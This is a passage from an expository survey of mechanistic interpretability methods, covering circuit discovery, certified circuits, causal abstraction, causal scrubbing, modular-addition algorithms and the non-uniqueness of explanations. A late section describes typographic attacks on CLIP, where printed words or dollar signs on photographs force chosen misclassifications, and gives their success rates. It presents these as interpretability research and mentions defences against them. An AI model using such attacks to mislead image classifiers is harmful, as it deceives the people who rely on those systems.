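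This seems to contradict the mild effect of paraphrasing in the table. A likely reason is that Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which can blend several circuits into one. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed that such blending happens and that faithfulness does not reveal it. They ran a standard algorithm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with addition problems, questions about which object is in which box, and an equal mixture of the two. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

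| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixture of tasks looks excellent on both, but it shares 55% of its edges with only the boxes circuit and 15% with only the addition circuit. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would have reported a single mechanism.

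Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks by varying the wording, the subject matter or the number of items. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that each stayed faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Among the indirect-object variants, both circuits stayed faithful in just 3 of 21 pairs. A circuit found with a few templates therefore doesn't justify a claim as broad as "this is how the model identifies indirect objects". The claim is easier to test if the researcher names in advance the other wordings on which the circuit should stay faithful.

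### What certificates guarantee

Newer methods attach mathematical guarantees to parts of this process. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the dependence on the choice of prompts. Their procedure can be used with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, and run the algorithm on what is left. Repeat this 1,000 times.
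2. Count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its estimated probability of selection is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if its probability of being left out is. Otherwise abstain, which also keeps it out of the final circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, a decision to include or exclude a component would then be the same for every dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

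$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings for the main image experiments, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Covering five changes at the same threshold would mean deleting about 89% of the examples each time, which requires a large dataset. With enough examples, Anani and colleagues reached a radius of 59.

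In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks had 58% and 75% fewer edges, respectively, than the standard algorithm's best circuits, and both kinds of circuit answered every test prompt correctly. Like Shi and colleagues' removals, this result suggests that many edges in ordinary circuits are artifacts of the dataset.

The certificate covers stability, not correctness, so an algorithm that always returned the same wrong circuit would get a perfect certificate. The accuracy figures do not show correctness either. On a collection of difficult photographs, Anani and colleagues' certified circuits for an image classifier were 94% accurate, while the full network was 7% accurate. Circuits that do so much better than the network are not reproducing what it does. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so one that answered "crocodile"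 to everything would score 100% on crocodiles.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the habit of checking results while an experiment is running. A researcher might check after 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts and stop when the score looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes the number of prompts was fixed beforehand, so with repeated checks it will miss the true average more than 5% of the time. Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance of all containing the true average, no matter when the researcher stops.

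The simplest version allows this freedom but gives a wider interval. After 2,000 prompts, a standard formula for scores between 0 and 1 gives an interval of ±0.030 if the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance, and ±0.070 if not. In a better version, the researcher imagines a gambler for each possible value of the average. Each gambler bets that the scores will depart from that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the researcher can rule out any value whose gambler does. The interval narrows quickly when the scores vary little, and in Asiaee's test on GPT-2 Small it shrank to about ±0.005.

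That test used parts of the indirect-object circuit. For each part, Asiaee patched its activations from clean prompts into runs on corrupted prompts and measured the recovery.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts needed to certify 0.90 | Prompts needed to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (name movers) | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

A recovery of 0.90 can be certified for three heads almost as easily as for 13. The three heads do not carry out the whole task, because their stored activations already reflect the earlier heads' work. The certificate makes the recovery figure trustworthy, but high recovery is not a severe test of whether a circuit is complete. Asiaee acknowledges that the method establishes how well a quantity has been estimated, but not whether that quantity captures the mechanism.

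### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can also test discovery algorithms on Tracr networks, but the weights of these networks do not resemble those that training produces. InterpBench, a benchmark described in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), narrows this gap by training a new transformer to implement the same circuit as a Tracr network with more natural weights. Another benchmark, MIB, also includes ordinary trained models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports continuing doubts about whether results on synthetic networks carry over to naturally trained ones.

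Researchers have no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for naturally trained transformers, so they sometimes use the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand as the reference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that no combination of method and metric recovers all of that circuit. This is weak evidence against the algorithms, because about a fifth of the circuit's edges are dispensable. The software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes comparisons with suitable baselines easier to run by bringing together thirteen discovery algorithms, six kinds of diagnostic test and matched baselines.

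Even in a compiled network, the correct circuit depends on the method used to remove connections. Miller and colleagues examined the Tracr network that computes the share of tokens that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which the network needs but which is the same in every prompt. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit if its value is set to zero, which destroys the information, but not if its value is replaced with one from another prompt, which changes nothing. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had used zeros to define the correct circuits for two Tracr networks but replacements from other prompts to search for them, and the algorithms it tested appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used replacements from other prompts for both steps and adapted the algorithms to work on connections,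 all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

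## Matching a whole algorithm to a network

Researchers who find a circuit still have to work out what its components compute. They can also start with a complete algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. The algorithm specifies what each intermediate step contains, so it predicts what should happen when a researcher changes any of those steps.

### Swapping an intermediate result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that the network computes $a+b$, stores the result at some internal site, and then adds $c$. Correct answers cannot confirm this, because a network that started with $b+c$ would give the same totals.

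An interchange intervention can tell the two apart. It is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the new output. The researcher runs the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7), then repeats the base run with the site's activation copied from the source run.

- If the site stores $a+b$, it now contains 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.
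- If the site stores $b+c$, it now contains 12, and the network should output 1 + 12 = 13.
- If the network does not use the site, the output should stay at 6.

The source (4, 5, 6), which Geiger and colleagues use in their example, could not distinguish these two hypotheses because both predict 12. But for numbers from 0 to 9, the two make the same prediction for only 6.7% of all pairs of inputs, so random swaps would soon show which one is wrong.

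If the predictions hold for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for a site that stores $c$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This still doesn't establish where the network adds $a$ and $b$, because a site that holds them separately, for later layers to add, would also give 12 after the swap. To find out whether the network has already added them, a researcher could check whether inputs that begin with 1, 2 and with 3, 0 produce the same activation at the site.

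Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

Ordinary accuracy is the special case of IIA in which the base and the source are the same input. A network can be perfectly accurate in this sense and still fail other swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that answers correctly for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network departs from the algorithm in six of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

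There is no agreed pass mark for IIA, and the same score can mean different things on different tasks. In the addition example, the wrong hypothesis would score about 7%. On a task with only two possible answers, a wrong hypothesis could easily score 50%.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on networks that judge how two sentences relate. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They hypothesised that a network first compares matching phrases, such as "baker" and "angry baker", and then combines the results. A version of BERT that got 88% of the test pairs right partly matched this algorithm. A recurrent network that got 46% right did not match it. The method therefore does not find the algorithm in every network, although it was easy to reject in the recurrent network, which could not do the task.

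### Searching for the matching subspace

The algorithm does not show where the network stores a variable, which may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method at the centre of the dispute over patching a direction, looks for the place automatically. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it. The search rotates the activations so that a variable can occupy the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated vector, and swaps only those:

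$$h_{\text{patched}} = R^{\top}\big(P R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - P) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, this is the same as patching a single direction. An optimiser adjusts $R$, but not the network's weights, until the outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this kind of search to Alpaca, a language model.

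Because the algorithm supplies the target outputs during the search, a high score may partly reflect the search's flexibility. A low score isn't conclusive either. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers must choose which alignments to test and may miss an existing structure if they choose the wrong ones.

### Causal scrubbing

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, Chan and colleagues (2022), of an AI safety research group, describe a test that works the other way round. With interchange interventions, the researcher predicts how the output will change. With causal scrubbing, the researcher makes every replacement that should leave performance unchanged if the hypothesis is true. In the addition example, it would work like this for the input (1, 2, 3):

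1. Replace the activation at the site that supposedly stores $a+b$ with the activation from a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8).
2. Replace the activations that are irrelevant according to the hypothesis with activations from random inputs.
3. Do the same for the earlier steps that feed into the site, all the way back to the input, and make all the replacements in a single run.
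4. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's average loss (its error) with the original loss.

The result is the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after a replacement that destroys the relevant information altogether.

Redwood Research first applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A balanced string has equally many opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before it opens, so "())(" is unbalanced. The researchers hypothesised that two attention heads compare the counts and a third checks the order. The score could have been higher, so they revised the hypothesis to say that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. They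 then added detail about where all three heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Performance recovered | Accuracy of the scrubbed model |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare counts, one checks the order | 88% | 88% |
| The first two heads also check the first bracket | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how the heads get their information | 72% | 82% |

A score of 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance, matching the share of balanced strings, would have scored about 87%. The scale's zero point is so low because the researchers set it by shuffling the outputs of a very confident model, and this loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The same effect lowers the scrubbed model's score, but its accuracy still beats the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". The detailed hypothesis therefore contains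 information about the model, but the recovery score alone is not enough to tell how much.

In the second test, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* split the standard two-step account of induction heads into three claims about a two-layer model without MLPs. The induction heads' keys depend only on the first-layer head that records the preceding token at each position, while their queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves. Tested separately, the claims about keys, queries and values recovered 79%, 51% and 90% of the performance, but tested together they recovered only 35%.

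The team then revised the hypothesis four times:

| Revision | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Include the average effect of every first-layer head on the current and preceding tokens | 62% |
| Let keys and queries draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact, three of which attend to earlier copies of the current token | 91% |
| Treat those three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

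The last version scores lower than the one before it but makes a more specific claim, so the researchers have more replacements to make. The hypothesis failed at first and improved as a result. However, the team used the score to guide the revisions, so 86% on the same data is weaker evidence than 86% on new text would be. The low first score was little surprise, since some researchers from the original work on induction heads had predicted it roughly when the team asked them to guess.

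### When a false hypothesis passes

Causal scrubbing can reject false hypotheses. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* demonstrates this with a program that adds four digits in a known order. The researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The true order gave a loss of zero, as did the order that only swaps the first two digits, which leaves the intermediate sums unchanged. The more sums an order got wrong, the higher the loss.

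But they also constructed false hypotheses that recovered 100% of the performance. In one case, a program adds several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

| True last number | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
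| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 before and after the replacement because the improvement in the second row cancels out the damage in the third. Checking each input separately would reveal the problem. Cancellation is more likely when the original model is often wrong, since a perfect model has no errors for a replacement to correct.

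Redwood Research points out other limits. If two properties nearly always occur together in the data, it is hard to tell from scrubbing which one a component detects. For example, 88% might have seemed good enough for the bracket model if nobody had thought of checking the first bracket. A hypothesis can also look better than it is if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. Finally, the test cannot check how components carry out a step, so a hypothesis that a group of them sorts a list will pass whichever sorting method they use.

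Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples, and recommends judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on small models, and that an explanation of how networks do modular addition had held up when tested with it.

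### Two algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer trained on this kind of sum and concluded that it adds angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, confirmed this for a similar transformer, but found another algorithm in networks with a slightly different design.

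In both algorithms, the network places each number $t$ on a circle at the angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the number of hours and $k$ is a whole number. In the Clock algorithm, it multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs in a way that adds their angles. In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two inputs and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in. The logits for a possible answer $c$ are

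$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both formulas give the correct answer the highest logit, but the extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the Pizza logit for the correct answer to 3 + 5 is $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$. For 1 + 7 it is zero, as it is for every other possible answer. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although they add up to 10 instead of 8. A Pizza network with a single circle should therefore fail on opposite or nearly opposite numbers, while a Clock network should not.

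Zhong and colleagues tested this with $p = 59$ on two one-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention weights, which make it harder for the model to multiply its inputs. They measured gradient symmetry, which is how similarly the output responds to small changes in the two input vectors. They also measured distance irrelevance, which is how little the logit of the correct answer depends on $a-b$.

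| Measure | Clock prediction | Pizza prediction | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | Low | Near 100% | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | Usually 0.4 to 1 | Usually 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

With only one of its circles, the fixed-attention network had zero accuracy at certain distances between the inputs, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The wrong algorithm can therefore seem to fit quite well if nobody has a better one to compare it with.

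The Clock hypothesis survives for the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, but not as a general account of how small networks add. Some of their evidence could not have distinguished the two algorithms. For example, they showed that removing a few key frequencies (values of $k$) ruins performance while removing others does not. A Pizza network also depends on a few frequencies, so it should pass the same test. Both kinds of network also have circles, so finding circles does not show which algorithm a network uses.

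Even the Clock network did not behave entirely as predicted. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of its circles, the correct logit varied with $a+b$, although the formula gives the same value for every sum. They suspect that the last step is imprecise. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reported that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. This is compatible with the earlier results, because two networks can follow the same general plan but carry out its steps differently.

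### Two explanations of the same network

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks. For another mathematical task, combining permutations (ways of reordering a list), two teams found different algorithms in the same kind of network, trained with the same set-up. For example, exchanging the first and third of four items and then reversing the list turns 1 2 3 4 into 4 1 2 3.

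Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment for lists of five and six items in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They concluded that the networks sort permutations into sets and use these sets to narrow down the answer.

The simplest case depends on whether each permutation is even or odd, meaning that it takes an even or odd number of swaps of two items. Combining two permutations gives an even one if they are of the same kind and an odd one otherwise. Suppose a neuron receives +1 for an even first permutation and −1 for an odd one, and the reverse for the second permutation. If both are of the same kind, the inputs cancel out. If the first is even and the second odd, they add up to 2 and the neuron activates. If the first is odd and the second even,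 they add up to −2, which the neuron's nonlinear function turns into zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers this last case. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for this purpose.

Other neurons work in a similar way with sets such as "all permutations that put item 5 first". When such a neuron activates, the answer cannot belong to its set. Five items have 25 combinations of item and position, which together are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

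This hypothesis predicts that the input a neuron receives from one permutation will be almost the same for all members of a set and differ sharply between sets. Stander and colleagues could check this directly, and nearly every neuron showed the pattern, which they had first noticed in a histogram. They also ran causal experiments on the properties of the proposed circuit and concluded that their account was faithful. But they found it hard to work out why the two teams had reached different conclusions, and took this as a warning against placing too much confidence in such explanations, even for a one-layer network on a task that mathematicians understand completely.

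### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an explanation by what it helps to prove about the network, such as "this network answers at least 95% of all inputs correctly". The simplest way to prove this is to run the network on every input. For a network that finds the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, that means $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that the network handles many of these inputs in the same way.

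The proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation leads to a long proof or a weak guarantee. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. A valid proof covers every input, so, unlike a high causal scrubbing score, its guarantee cannot result from errors that happen to cancel out.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for small transformers that find the largest number in a list, and tried them on 151 trained networks. Proofs that relied on more understanding of the mechanism were shorter, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was that a network's weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for all of them, and these allowances add up, which makes the method hard to extend to large models.

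Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the same standard to the networks that combine permutations. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations, so by this test both were incomplete. With their own explanation, which draws on both, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for nearly half of the networks.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

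A proof or a swap test can eliminate a bad explanation, but several incompatible ones may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied how many remain by using networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true.

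There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such algorithms that a network of this depth could carry out. They looked for explanations in two ways.

Starting from circuits, they tested every part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign logical operations to its neurons so that each neuron's activations fit its operation. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

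They started with only two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could store each one's intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm. The strictest score available for matching an algorithm to a network therefore did not show which algorithm the network used, or where in the network it ran.

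The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two mappings as incompatible if they place the same operation in different neurons, but if one neuron passes a result to another, swapping the value of either could have the same effect. The tests also had little power to reject a wrong algorithm, because two true-or-false inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source for each variable, and each swap has only two possible outcomes. Adding three digits allows a million pairs and 28 possible outcomes, so a wrong algorithm has far more chances to fail.

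Méloux and colleagues then varied the number of neurons per layer and trained many networks on different logical operations:

| Neurons per layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of perfect mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several operations at once, probably because it had less spare capacity. But the decline levelled off at about four operations, and many explanations remained. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one, since several were usually equally simple.

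### When any algorithm fits any network

The learned search uses only rotations as mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, they can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

The reason is that the mapping itself can perform the algorithm's computation. If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from them and compute any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the mapping can choose activations that make the remaining layers produce the required answer. The match then shows only that the network's activations differ between inputs and that the network can produce every answer.

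The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for most networks but note that the second and third can fail. For instance, a language model's final layer may be too narrow for some tokens in a large vocabulary to ever be the top choice.

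They also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice, using Pythia language models and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appear in the same order both times or are reversed the second time. With a flexible mapping, they reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a model that can.

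Two of their results show that the problem has limits. On a different task, even their most flexible mapping matched one of three algorithms no better than chance, which they attribute to a lack of capacity. A mapping for the name task also had low IIA on names that were not in its training data. If it had captured how the model tracks the order of names, it should have worked for new names too.

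### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response to these results is that science often does not need unique explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If an explanation predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it, it may not matter that another would work equally well.

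This reply is convincing when the explanations agree on every case that anyone cares about, but explanations that agree on the tests so far may disagree on later ones. Clock and Pizza give the same answers to ordinary sums, yet only one predicts failures on opposite numbers when a single circle is left. A safety team that relied on the wrong explanation would be surprised by such a case. So the reply supports keeping several explanations only until someone finds an experiment on which they differ.

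Another response is to restrict the mappings. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, IIA in the largest Pythia model they tested rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy during training, and approached 100% only at the end. We would expect this if the score reflected something the model had learned. But a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even this restricted mapping may learn part of the task.

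The restriction also relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had found no case in which a pretrained large language model stores an algorithm's variable non-linearly. They have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, so a failed search with rotations does not prove that an algorithm is absent. Researchers can avoid this assumption by instead requiring that a mapping work on new kinds of input and fail on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings met neither requirement.

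Méloux and colleagues accept that results from tiny networks may be misleading. Language models learn many tasks, which might reduce the number of valid explanations, but they are also far larger, which might increase it. As a step towards larger models, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. The number for a language model is unknown because nobody can list all its explanations.

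Work from 2026 has done more to make individual scores reliable than to reduce the number of rival algorithms. Asiaee extends confidence sequences to interchange interventions and points out that an IIA is meaningless until the researcher specifies how to choose the swaps. Swapping each variable with a probability of 10% tests a much weaker claim than swapping each with a probability of 50%. Researchers can also concentrate on the swaps most likely to fail, as long as they give those results less weight in the average. If a kind of swap makes up 1% of the intended tests but 50% of those carried out, each of its results counts for a fiftieth. Researchers then need fewer tests to find the cases that refute an algorithm, but two rival algorithms that both match the network on the chosen swaps would still receive the same certificate.

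## Predicting behaviour not yet observed

Two algorithms that match a network on every swap so far may still give different outputs on an untested input. The strictest test of an explanation is therefore to build it from one set of observations and use it to predict what will happen on new inputs, in another model or after another training run. The prediction should also be more accurate than one made without looking inside the network.

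Fitting known behaviour is weaker evidence than predicting new behaviour, because a researcher can choose the explanation to suit what is already known. Suppose a researcher has ten yes-or-no observations of a network and considers 1,024 explanations, each of which implies a different sequence of ten answers. One of them will match all ten observations even if every explanation is wrong. If the match is luck and each new answer is equally likely to be yes or no, that explanation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting the next ten observations correctly.

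The comparison with an outsider matters because many forecasts are easy. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, anyone who always forecasts a correct answer will be right 90% of the time. In the film-review example, one explanation predicted that "waste" would also lower the score of "don't waste another minute, go and see it". Somebody who had only seen that reviews containing the word got lower scores might make the same forecast.

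### Images built from neuron descriptions

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used descriptions of neurons to construct inputs they expected a network to misclassify. The network recognises scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. For each of 512 neurons in a late layer, an algorithm searched for a logical formula that matched the parts of images where the neuron was most active. One formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

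The formulas matched the neurons' activations loosely. Mu and Andreas scored each formula with the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between the area that activated the neuron and the area that fitted the formula. The average score was 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts and 0.059 for single concepts.

Some forecasts succeeded anyway. One neuron responds to water that isn't blue and contributes to the answer "swimming hole", so colouring the water blue should change the network's answer. The answer changed to "grotto", as it did in other networks trained on the same photographs. Another neuron contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", but this error did not carry over to the other networks in the same way. The igloo result is better evidence for the neuron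 descriptions, because someone who knew only the training photographs would have had no reason to expect an error specific to this network.

Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons is active when the second sentence contains "nobody", and this activity makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction". Mu and Andreas paired "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" with "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The sentences do not contradict each other, but the network answered "contradiction", as predicted.

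An outsider could also have made this prediction, because earlier researchers had found that "nobody" is strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. But Lee and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on such sentence pairs do not necessarily rely on the shortcuts in their data. The neuron gave Mu and Andreas a reason to think that this network did.

They built these examples by hand from neurons whose descriptions looked suspicious, so the examples show that such forecasts can succeed but not how often. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automated the process and added controls in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. CLIP is an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into vectors in the same space, placing a photograph close to a caption that fits it. To classify an image, a user writes one caption per category and picks the caption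 whose vector is closest to the image's.

Gandelsman and colleagues measured how each neuron affects CLIP's output through later attention heads, and described that effect as a sum of a few words or phrases. One neuron, for example, pushes the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". If two concepts share a neuron, adding one of them to a picture might make CLIP report the other. They tested this as follows:

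1. For a pair of categories such as dog and deer, find the 100 neurons that most affect the choice between them.
2. Collect the 25 words that contribute most through these neurons.
3. Have a language model write descriptions of images that contain a dog and some of these words, but nothing related to deer.
4. Have an image generator draw them, and count how many of 100 images CLIP classifies as a deer.

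In one control, they used random neurons. In another, they ignored the neurons and took the words closest to the difference between the two categories' captions. The table gives averages over three rounds.

| Object in the image | Wrong answer sought | Fooled, using neuron descriptions | Fooled, using similar words | Fooled, using random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
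| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The neuron descriptions did best on all five pairs, although the lead for birds and frogs is smaller than the variation between rounds. The similar words are a reasonable stand-in for an outsider's forecast, so looking at the neurons improved the prediction. But CLIP still classified at least 77 of every 100 images correctly. Researchers could use the descriptions to predict a higher error rate, but not to predict which images would produce the errors. Gandelsman and colleagues note that the image generator sometimes leaves out requested objects and that other neurons may have the opposite effect.

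### Text labels that fool CLIP

An earlier set of predictions about CLIP had much higher success rates. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons that respond to a concept both in pictures and in writing. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. If this neuron helps CLIP recognise piggy banks, writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog should make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

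To test such forecasts, Goh and colleagues printed a text at the same eight places on 1,000 photographs. An attack succeeded if the forecast category became CLIP's top answer and had not been the top answer before. The text changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these results, among others:

| Text on the photograph | Forecast answer | Source of the idea | Success rate |
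|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | A neuron | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | A search through category names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | A neuron | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | A neuron | 36.4% |

These are severe tests, because the photographs come from a collection with 1,000 categories and a random disturbance would rarely produce the category named in advance. However, studying the neurons may not have been necessary to devise the attacks. Goh and colleagues found "shark", "pizza" and several other attacks by trying out category names. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read, and proposed this kind of attack once the team knew that CLIP used text to classify images.

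The neurons were most useful for finding texts that do not name the category, such as the dollar signs. But a person who knew that CLIP could read might have thought of such a text without the neurons, such as "meow" for a cat. A fair comparison would ask people who know this about CLIP to list texts and measure how often those texts succeed.

The attacks show only which category name on a given list CLIP ranks highest. This is a narrower claim than that CLIP mistakes the dog for a piggy bank, because CLIP might rank "a dog with dollar signs written over it" higher if the list included that description.

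To defend against this behaviour, later researchers have looked for the parts of CLIP responsible for it. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) prints the name of a random category at a random place on each image and uses linear probes to find the layers that process the text.

### Forecasts from circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made predictions about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then drew an attribution graph for each prompt, showing how these features affect one another and the output. The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given and includes error terms for what the features fail to capture.

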